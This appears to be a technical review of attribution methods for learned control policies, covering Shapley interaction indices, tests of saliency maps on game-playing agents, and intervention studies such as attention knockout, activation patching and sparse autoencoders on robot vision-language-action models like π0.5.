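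Interaction indices should not be added to Shapley effects, because Shapley effects already include a share of every interaction. For the toy policy, the total would be 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.8 instead of 1. The appendix of *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) describes several variants that do add up correctly. One of them, the Shapley–Taylor index for pairs, gives each input only its separate effect and divides larger interactions among the pairs they contain. For the variance of the third action, it gives 0 and 0.2 to the inputs and 0.8 to their pair, the same values a sensitivity analyst would report.

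### Estimating interactions

The same approach extends to groups of three or more inputs, but the computation needed rises quickly. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) notes that direct calculation for a group of k inputs takes 2ᵏ model evaluations for each set of other known inputs. The number of groups also grows, from 7,260 pairs to 287,980 triples for an image of 121 patches.

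The Archipelago method is a shortcut that measures a pair's interaction in only two cases, when no other inputs are known and when all of them are, and averages the two results. Enouen and Liu call it surprisingly robust at detecting interactions. It needs 14,764 evaluations to cover all pairs of 121 patches.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, avoid measuring pairs one by one by running the model on random subsets of the inputs and training decision trees to predict its output from which inputs are present. They then calculate the trees' interactions exactly. Because the trees only approximate the model, the researchers can also use the same samples to estimate and correct the errors in those interactions. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than two leading alternatives.

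The correction limits how large the groups can be. Thies and colleagues prove that, for groups of up to k of the n inputs, the correction's variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of samples. They therefore recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of samples is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. With 121 patches, that threshold is 121 for pairs but 14,641 for triples. At 0.079 seconds per decision, the robot policy would need about 19 minutes just to reach the threshold for triples. Without the correction, the estimates describe the trees, which can miss an interaction if its inputs never occur together on a path.

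Interactions also matter to analysts who want only Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) finds that including some interactions in the fitted model makes the estimated Shapley values considerably more accurate, but too many lead to overfitting.

### Synergy and redundancy

Two inputs can interact because each needs the other or because each can replace the other. Shapley values do not distinguish these cases. In the earlier example of an agent that reports the code of a safe, two documents each contained the code, and each got a Shapley value of 2.5. If each document instead contained half the code, and the answer became likely only with both, each would again get 2.5.

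| | Effect of removing one document | Effect of adding one to neither | Shapley value of each | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has the whole code | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Each has half the code | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

Adding one document at a time misses documents that have an effect only together, just as removing one at a time misses duplicates. The sign of the interaction index distinguishes the two cases. In an Atari study, Qian and colleagues describe each state by one Shapley value per feature and suggest that equal values reveal symmetries in the policy's reasoning. Features with equal values could be duplicates, or they could be useful only together.

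Enouen and Liu define synergy and redundancy for many situations at once. Let F be the output and f₁₂ the interaction effect of two inputs. The inputs interact if f₁₂ has a positive variance. The interaction is a synergy if its covariance with F is positive and a redundancy if it is negative. In the third action of the toy policy, f₁₂ = 2x₁x₂ has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 4 with the action, so it is a synergy. In the earlier example, where the action copies x₁ and x₂ is correlated with x₁, f₁₂ = −0.8x₂ has a covariance of −0.64 with the action, so it is a redundancy.

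This also explains the Shapley effects in the copying example. The separate effects of x₁ and x₂ have covariances of 1 and 0.64 with the action. Giving each input half of the −0.64 leaves 0.68 for x₁ and 0.32 for x₂.

However, "redundancy" can mean different things. Suppose a car brakes if either of two detectors reports a pedestrian, and each detector does so half the time, independently of the other. When both report a pedestrian, their interaction index for the decision to brake is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. *TN-SHAP-G* would call this redundancy, since either report is enough. Under Enouen and Liu's definition it is a synergy, because with independent inputs the covariance equals the variance of the interaction, so it can't be negative. Their definition depends on whether inputs share information across situations, not on whether one of them would have been enough in this situation.

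The sign of an interaction index can also mislead when actions are signed. In the plan (2, 0, −3), the index for the third action is −3 − 0 − (−1) + 0 = −2. The two inputs reinforce each other, since together they turn the steering further than the sum of their separate effects, but the negative sign suggests redundancy. Measuring steering angles in the opposite direction would make the index +2. The sign therefore indicates synergy or redundancy only for quantities with a natural zero and direction, such as explained variance or a return.

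### A test with additive models

Enouen and Liu propose a simple way to check whether Shapley values hide important interactions. The analyst trains an additive model, which adds up a separate function of each input, and compares its accuracy with that of the original model. They argue that if the additive model is as accurate, Shapley values are generally trustworthy.

An additive model of hourly demand for shared bicycles left 17.4 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.6 per cent for a neural network and 6.2 per cent for a model that includes interactions among a few inputs. A major reason for the gap is that the time of day affects demand differently on working days and days off. The gap was larger for images of birds. A neural network identified the species in 65.0 per cent of cases, compared with 33.2 per cent for a model that added up separate contributions from image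 patches. An engineer could fit an additive model to a driving policy's recorded steering commands in the same way.

The test can detect synergy, but it can miss redundancy. When the action is x₁, an additive model reproduces it perfectly, yet conditional Shapley values still credit a correlated input that the policy never uses. This follows from Enouen and Liu's proof that, when inputs are correlated, additive models can represent functions that Shapley values do not explain faithfully.

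This also affects their main example of redundancy, in which models predict the type of tree on a plot of land from inputs such as altitude and soil. The additive model was 72.4 per cent accurate, compared with 82.2 per cent for a model with interactions. The correlation between altitude and soil would not by itself make an additive model less accurate, so the gap suggests that some inputs also have a joint effect on the prediction.

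### Disturbances in a cell culture

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Interaction Effects of Policy-Augmented Bayesian Networks*, apply Shapley–Owen indices to sequential control in biomanufacturing, where living cells produce drugs. Their model describes how the state sₜ of the process changes under a policy π:

aₜ = π(sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + eₜ₊₁.

The state includes quantities such as the concentration of the product, and an action might be the rate at which nutrients enter the tank. The inputs to the analysis are the random disturbances e, and the output is the total reward. The attribution is closed-loop because the policy and the process respond to the disturbances. Because the process is uncertain, Zhao and colleagues average the indices over many versions of the model that are plausible given past data.

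To estimate the indices, they put the disturbances in random orders and measure each pair's interaction given the disturbances that come earlier in the order. Reusing results within an order saves about half the computation. A refined version runs further simulations for the pairs where they would reduce uncertainty most. In a test with six disturbances and 15 pairs, where they could calculate the explained variances exactly, the refined version was more accurate except when the number of simulations was very small. But the process in this test was linear, so the reward was a weighted sum of the disturbances, and any interaction came from correlated disturbances and not from the process.

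Their second example is nonlinear. Immature cells develop into the mature cells that the manufacturer wants, and the mature cells release an inhibitor that slows the growth of new ones. Diluting the medium removes some of the inhibitor, at a cost. The amounts of immature cells, mature cells and inhibitor each have their own disturbance in each period. The interactions between disturbances were largest in the early periods and shrank over time. Zhao and colleagues explain that the nonlinear process amplifies and accumulates early interactions until they affect the final output.

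This explanation is plausible, but they don't compare the interactions with the disturbances' separate effects. Early disturbances may have larger effects of both kinds because they have longer to act. The policy also isn't learned. It always halves the inhibitor concentration, whatever the state of the culture, so the result reflects the culture more than the controller. A policy that corrects disturbances could produce the opposite pattern. For the self-correcting car described earlier, the latest sensor error mattered most.

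Zhao and colleagues also let the acidity of the medium affect all three disturbances, which made the disturbances correlated. The indices grew in magnitude as the correlation became stronger. With correlated disturbances, the indices combine joint effects in the process with the influence of a common cause. Zhao and colleagues ran the analysis with and without correlation, which helps to tell the two apart.

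### Learning which regions work together

Blurring one part of an image at a time doesn't show which parts together are enough to produce the action. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues tested whether the highlighted parts were enough together, using game-playing agents and a simulated driving agent. They kept the parts of the image with high scores in each saliency map, replaced the rest with background, and checked how often the agent still chose its original action.

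| Percentage of actions reproduced | Greydanus and colleagues | Puri and colleagues | RISE | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9 | 16.9 | 80.5 | 95.9 |
| Enduro | 27.4 | 27.9 | 90.3 | 98.7 |
| Seaquest | 44.6 | 44.8 | 92.0 | 99.6 |
| MsPacman | 46.1 | 42.4 | 92.6 | 98.7 |
| VizDoom | 75.2 | 76.1 | 83.8 | 87.8 |
| Highway driving | 92.7 | 97.6 | 82.5 | 98.1 |

Unlike the methods of Greydanus and Puri, RISE hides random combinations of regions, but its maps spread importance over almost the whole image, so they explain little. Zuo and colleagues propose VisionMask, which trains a separate network to produce a mask for every possible action and leaves the agent unchanged.

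The training aims for the agent to still choose its action when given the mask for that action, and to be less likely to choose it when given the masks for other actions. When given only the part of the image outside a mask, the agent should have no preference among actions. A penalty keeps the masks small. In principle, these aims cover both kinds of interaction, because a mask must include all the regions that the agent needs together and any duplicate that would still reveal the action. In an experiment on Super Mario Bros, however, adding the requirement for the part outside the mask changed the results very little.

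The comparison favours VisionMask, because Zuo and colleagues trained it to reproduce the agent's action, while the older methods only measure how sensitive the agent is to each region. Its advantage in the driving environment was very small. In a separate study, more than 89 per cent of 63 participants said VisionMask's maps helped them understand the agent, but they did not rate maps from other methods.

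A mask shows which regions are enough together to produce the action, but not how much of the action comes from their interaction. The mask network also takes the whole image as input, so it could learn to pick out regions that trigger the right action even if the agent originally relied on others. All of the agents had discrete actions. For a continuous action such as steering, an analyst would need to decide how close two angles must be to count as the same action.

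### When a shorter report is enough

The number of terms in a full report doubles with each additional input. Six inputs give 63 terms besides the average, and 20 give more than a million. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) says that first-order and total indices together are satisfactory in practice when there are many inputs. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* recommends computing Shapley effects only if the gap between the two indices is large or the inputs are dependent.

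When inputs are independent, the sum of their total indices is a useful check for interactions. Owen calls this sum the mean dimension; it is the average number of inputs per effect, weighted by variance. If the sum is 1 + ε, interactions explain at most a share ε of the variance, and those among three or more inputs explain at most ε/2. In Owen's example of a river that may flood, the total indices of the eight inputs to the cost add up to about 1.18, so interactions explain at most 18 per cent of its variance. For the third action of the toy policy, the sum is 1.8, so the interaction needs to be reported.

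First-order and total indices can also identify an interacting pair if only two inputs have a total index that differs from their first-order index, because those two must then interact with each other. With more inputs, the indices may not identify the pairs. For example, let one policy output x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and another output x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, where the inputs are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. In both policies, every input has a first-order index of 0, a Shapley effect of 0.25 and a total index of 0.5, so these values can't show which inputs interact. An engineer who needs to know that has to examine pairs of inputs.

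Grouping inputs is often better for images, since single pixels mean little. An engineer could divide a road image into lane markings, other vehicles, signs and background, which reduces a full report to 15 terms. Grouping also suits redundant inputs, such as several copies of a speed sensor, because the group gets the credit its members would otherwise share. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a group's joint influence, which includes everything its members contribute, from their interaction, which leaves out their separate effects. However, grouping hides interactions within the group, so inputs that can fail independently, such as two cameras, should stay separate.

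Even a single pair of inputs may need more than one number if their interaction changes during a trajectory, as it did on the trading day described earlier.

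## How an attribution can be tested

Two attribution methods can rank the inputs of the same policy differently, and both rankings can look sensible. Researchers check such rankings with four kinds of test.

| Test | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Explain an artificial model whose workings the analyst already knows | A learned policy may behave quite differently |
| Faithfulness | Remove high-scoring inputs and measure how much the output changes | The result depends on what replaces them |
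| Rollouts | Change an input or part of the network and let the policy act | It takes many runs, and success rates can hide changes in behaviour |
| Prediction | Use the scores to predict behaviour in new conditions | A prediction can be right for an unrelated reason |

One method can do better than another on one test and worse on a second, as attention weights did against gradients in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments. Known-answer tests can also be circular, as in Janzing and colleagues' comparison of replacement rules.

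### Explanations of game-playing agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) warned early on that researchers were reading saliency maps as explanations without testing them. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on such maps. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

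Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations in modifiable versions of two Atari games. They changed the state of the game instead of its pixels, so the game itself drew every altered image. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. Their map highlighted the tunnel, but when they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting grew stronger in some positions and weaker in others. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, so the map is poor evidence that the agent learned to aim at tunnels in general.

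In Amidar, where the player walks through a maze and avoids enemies, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's performance to different degrees, but the score was about equally bright under each of them. Enemies also seemed brighter to observers when they were close to the player, but moving enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness.

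These experiments are stronger evidence against the explanations drawn from saliency maps than against the maps themselves. A network's response to a blurred patch need not predict its response to a different number in the same place. The Amidar map was partly right, since it marked the displayed score as important and altering the score did affect the agent. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which experiments can then test.

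### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang and colleagues presented a more ambitious set of tests at ICML 2026. They studied π0.5, a vision-language-action model that outputs chunks of continuous actions. They fine-tuned it on 18 simulated tasks, such as closing a jar, and tested it on those tasks and 23 others.

Their Interventional Significance Score, the average of squared action changes mentioned earlier, uses random masks on a 7-by-7 grid. Each mask leaves a cell of the image sharp with probability p and blurs it otherwise. The policy outputs the action aₖ for the image with mask k, and the action a for the clean image. With N masks, the score of cell i is

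Sᵢ = Σ |aₖ − a|² (1 − mᵢₖ) / N(1 − p),

where mᵢₖ is 1 if mask k leaves the cell sharp and 0 if it blurs it. The denominator is the expected number of masks that blur cell i. The score therefore estimates the average squared change in the action when cell i is blurred, whatever else is blurred at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues use 100 masks and p = 0.3, so a typical mask blurs about 70 per cent of the image. They chose these settings because they changed the actions least, which is an odd criterion because the method is supposed to detect change. The average change was also larger with 200 masks than with 100, although adding masks should only make the average more precise, not change its expected size.

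### An irrelevant region with a high score

A small example with a known answer shows how the score behaves. Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C. Blurring A changes the action by 2, blurring B changes it by 1, blurring both changes it by 3, and blurring C has no effect. Each mask blurs each region with probability one half.

When a mask blurs A, it also blurs B half the time, so the squared change is 4 or 9 and A's score is the average, 6.5. For B, the squared change is 1 or 9, which gives a score of 5. When a mask blurs C, it may also blur A, B, both or neither, so C scores (0 + 1 + 4 + 9)/4 = 3.5.

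| Region | Squared change when blurred alone | Score | Score minus the average over all masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6.5 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

Region C is irrelevant, yet it gets more than half the score of A, the most important region, because C is sometimes blurred at the same time as regions that do affect the action. With masks that blur 70 per cent of the image, the scores are 7.5, 6.6 and 5.5, so C gets almost three quarters of A's score.

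The formal definition of the score in the same paper avoids this problem because it replaces one part of the input at a time and leaves the rest visible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the masked version is an absolute measure and defend it only for ranking, since subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the order. The order is right in this example, but it can be wrong when regions push the action in opposite directions. If blurring B changes the action by −1 instead of +1, the scores of A, B and C are 2.5, 1 and 1.5. C, the irrelevant region, now ranks above B because blurring B partly undoes the effect of blurring A.

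Random error makes the ranking even less reliable. Suppose ten of the 49 cells in a 7-by-7 grid each change the action by 1, their effects add up, and the other 39 have no effect. With p = 0.3, a relevant cell has an expected score of 55.2 and an irrelevant one 51.1. With 100 masks, an irrelevant cell would outscore a given relevant one about a fifth of the time. The published algorithm draws the masks once for a whole sequence of images, so averaging over the sequence would remove little of this error. Real effects rarely add up this simply, and one dominant region would be much easier to find.

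Subtracting the average change over all masks would give irrelevant regions an expected score of zero without running the policy again. This matters most when reporting a region's share of the influence.

### Maps that change with the action

Zhang and colleagues tested their score's faithfulness by altering the irrelevant parts of images from 1,000 episodes. They changed the texture, warped the shapes or blurred random patches, then checked whether the map changed more when the action changed more. Across the three alterations, the correlation between the two changes was 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for their score. It was 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention weights, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for a map based on the size of the network's internal image vectors.

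In a robustness test, they added noise to irrelevant regions in 200 episodes where the noise hardly changed the action, so a good map should stay the same. The cosine similarity between the maps before and after adding noise (1 means identical up to scale) was 0.995 for their score, 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for vector size.

Neither test checks whether a map highlights the right place. If a programming error turned every map upside down, none of these results would change. The comparison in the faithfulness test also favours a score computed from actions over attention weights in the image encoder, because such a score is almost certain to change when the actions change, while the attention weights contain no direct information about the action.

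Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure for maps without negative scores. If the scores 6.5, 5 and 3.5 are put in reverse order, the ranking is reversed, but the similarity between the two maps is still 0.89. A removal test like that of Agrawal and colleagues, with random cells for comparison, would be more informative.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

To predict a policy's success, Zhang and colleagues divide each image into the robot, the objects and surfaces it needs for the task, and everything else, which they call nuisance. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the proportion of the image's highest-scoring parts that lie in the nuisance region. A high ratio suggests that the policy relies on shadows or background textures.

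The paper describes the calculation in three ways. In the main text, the highest-scoring parts are those that together account for the top k per cent of the total score. In an appendix, they are the highest-scoring pixels. A formula for the other two kinds of map instead uses the nuisance region's share of the total score. The choice matters because irrelevant cells do not score zero. In the example with 49 cells, the 39 irrelevant ones make up 80 per cent of the image and receive 78 per cent of the total score. A ratio based on total score would therefore mostly measure how much of the image is background. Selecting a fixed number of top pixels avoids this problem, except when pixels are ranked wrongly.

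The main result comes from 41 tasks, each run 25 times under each of five random seeds, or 5,125 rollouts in total. Each combination of task and seed gives one success rate and one ratio. With a cut-off of k = 10 per cent, the correlation between the two is −0.77, so the robot succeeded less often on tasks where more of the influence seemed to come from nuisance regions.

This is the strongest correlation among the five cut-offs that Zhang and colleagues plotted. The correlations at 1, 5, 15 and 20 per cent were also negative, though they describe those at 1 and 20 per cent as slightly weaker. The finding therefore does not depend on a single cut-off, but −0.77 probably overstates the strength of the correlation somewhat, because they chose the cut-off using the same data.

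The 205 data points also contain less information than their number suggests, because 13 of the 18 trained tasks had exactly the same success rate under all five seeds. Treating the 41 tasks as the independent observations gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.61 to −0.87, so the relationship is still clearly strong.

It is less clear what the ratio predicts. Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as evidence about generalisation, and the average success rate fell from 59 per cent on trained tasks to 24 per cent on new ones. But some tasks are harder than others. The robot never succeeded at three of the tasks it was trained on, including placing cups on a holder, yet it removed a USB stick from a computer in 98 per cent of trials without training on that task. Tasks with small objects may be harder and also have more background in the image, which would produce a correlation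 even if relying on the background caused no failures.

A stricter test would change only the background and check whether the ratio predicts how much performance falls. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model, and they also note that the ratio needs accurate outlines of the nuisance regions, which a simulator provides but a real camera does not.

### Removing language in two ways

Other researchers intervene inside the network while the robot acts in a closed loop. Two studies of π0.5 reach similar conclusions about the influence of the written instruction.

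Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) compared several robot policies in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. In an early abstract based on more than 25,000 rollouts of three models, they reported that vision completely dominates language. Robots succeeded about as often with an empty instruction as with the correct one. The instructions could still be identified from the networks' internal activations with 99.3 per cent accuracy, so they concluded that the models encode the instruction but do not use it.

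The current version, with more than 420,000 rollouts and six models, contradicts the stronger part of this claim. It finds that language matters when the scene does not reveal the task. On the Goal tasks of LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark, an empty instruction reduced π0.5's success rate from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent. Models also differ greatly. With an empty instruction on the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but SmolVLA never did.

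Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, used attention knockout, which stops one part of a network from using information from another. π0.5 first processes the images and the instruction together, then generates actions using the results. This let them block the exchange between images and instruction in the first stage, and the action generator's access to the instruction in the second. Blocking both cuts off the language entirely, much as an empty instruction does. The table compares the success rates of π0.5 in the two studies, in per cent.

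| LIBERO tasks | Normal (Shi) | Language blocked (Shi) | Normal (Grant) | Empty instruction (Grant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 96.0 | 10.5 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| Object | 99.5 | 46.0 | 91.0 | 31.6 |
| Spatial | 98.5 | 70.5 | 91.0 | 55.0 |
| LIBERO-10 | 93.5 | 71.5 | 86.4 | 56.6 |

The two interventions produce the same ranking of tasks, although one changes the input and the other changes the flow of information inside the network. This is good evidence that the effect comes from the missing language and not from a quirk of either method.

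Single knockouts are harder to interpret. When Shi and colleagues hid only the instruction from the action generator, success on the Goal tasks stayed at 96.5 per cent. The policy may still have used language there, because the image representations had already absorbed information from the instruction. On LIBERO-10, blocking only the exchange in the first stage reduced success to zero. Hiding the instruction from the action generator as well raised it to 71.5 per cent, so missing language cannot explain the zero. More likely, the blocked exchange created an unfamiliar representation of the instruction, which made the action generator produce the wrong actions. Like marginal replacement, knockouts can be misleading because they test the network in states that do not occur in normal operation.

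A similar caution applies to OpenVLA, whose success fell to zero on all four sets of tasks when the action generator could not read the prompt. The image comes first in this model and each position can read only earlier ones, so the prompt positions may also carry information from the image. Shi and colleagues did show that not every knockout is destructive, since hiding only the newline token lowered OpenVLA's success by just 0.4 percentage points. They describe their method as a test of what the policy needs, and leave it to others to test what would be enough to produce its behaviour.

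### Activations from another task

Grant and colleagues tested whether a policy's internal activations are enough to determine its actions. They recorded the activations during one task and inserted them while the policy attempted another task in a different scene. Excluding near-ties, they found that π0.5's actions were closer to those of the recorded task 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA and 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5. GR00T's figure fell to 6.7 per cent when they compared hand movements instead of actions, so the result depends heavily on the measure used.

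They conclude that the policies have learned motor programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. They support this with a test on a real robot arm, in which they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its place in the recording and inserted the recorded activations. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because, in π0.5, the intervention comes close to replaying the recorded actions. For every action in the chunk, it replaced the activations at the last two layers of the part that generates actions with recorded ones, and little computation remains after that point. On the real arm, it also reused the random noise from the recording. A robot that replays old actions will reach for the object's old position, whatever its policy has learned. Without the inserted activations, the same arm went to the object's new position,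 so its policy could use visual input.

The experiment shows that these layers are enough to determine the movement, but it cannot show which inputs normally do so. The cited benchmarks, in which policies fail when objects are moved by a few centimetres, are better evidence for the claim about fixed positions.

### Features that respond to events

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller internal components using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a policy's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a language model, researchers can often name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Robot actions have no such text, so Jin and colleagues used events in the robot's movement instead.

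They reduced the path of the robot's hand to a few key moments, chosen so that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. They then grouped moments that recur across rollouts, such as grasping or releasing an object, and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at these moments. Finally, they set one highly ranked feature at a time to zero during new rollouts. The table shows the resulting success rates in per cent for selected layers.

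| | No change | Event features | Features most active throughout | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5, action generator, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

For OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity clearly helps identify influential features. For the action generator of π0.5, the most active features matter at least as much as those selected by timing, and removing almost any highly ranked feature stops the robot from working. Jin and colleagues rightly interpret this as general sensitivity rather than evidence that the features control particular events. Even for OpenVLA, removing features selected for one task reduced success on other tasks by nearly as much.

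The study also shows that success rates can miss changes in movement. Amplifying one feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, but it still succeeded in all 30 trials. Jin and colleagues had picked this feature at random, so a feature can influence the movement even if its rank is unremarkable.

Another result shows that open-loop accuracy can be misleading. At layer 24 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder reproduced 99.8 per cent of the variance in the activations, but when the policy ran on this reproduction, its success rate fell from 68 to 0.2 per cent. Jin and colleagues explain that small errors can shift an action into a different numerical category and then build up from step to step. In the main experiment, they avoided most of this damage by adding only the effect of the changed feature to the original activations.

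The method can find only events visible in the hand's movement, so it misses an object slipping while the hand continues on its path. Jin and colleagues also do not trace a feature back to the part of the image that activates it, so their results cannot directly confirm or refute a saliency map.

### Where maps and interventions agree

Shi and colleagues provide the closest comparison between input attribution and rollouts, having masked parts of the image while the robot acted. Painting over the target objects with background lowered π0.5's success rate by 76 percentage points on average. Hiding the gripper also lowered it considerably, while hiding the rest of the arm had much less effect. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' attribution maps for closing a jar, in which the highest scores in the wrist camera's image lie on the gripper fingers and the lid. The agreement is encouraging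 but loose, because the two groups used different tasks and separately fine-tuned versions of π0.5.

The two studies differ more about the background. Zhang and colleagues assume that an ideal policy would not need it, but when Shi and colleagues masked it, the average success of every model they tested fell. The policies may use the background to judge where things are, which would not necessarily be a mistake, or the masked images may have been too unlike the training images. Replacing the background with one from another real scene would help separate these explanations.

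Attention maps agree less well with the interventions. The image patch with the most attention lay on the robot or a relevant object in 96 per cent of OpenVLA's steps but only 63 per cent of π0.5's. Yet when Shi and colleagues stopped the action generator from reading the image, π0.5 failed almost completely on all four sets of tasks, while OpenVLA kept a success rate of 44 per cent on the Spatial tasks. So a map that highlights the right object does not show how much the policy depends on the image of that object when generating actions.
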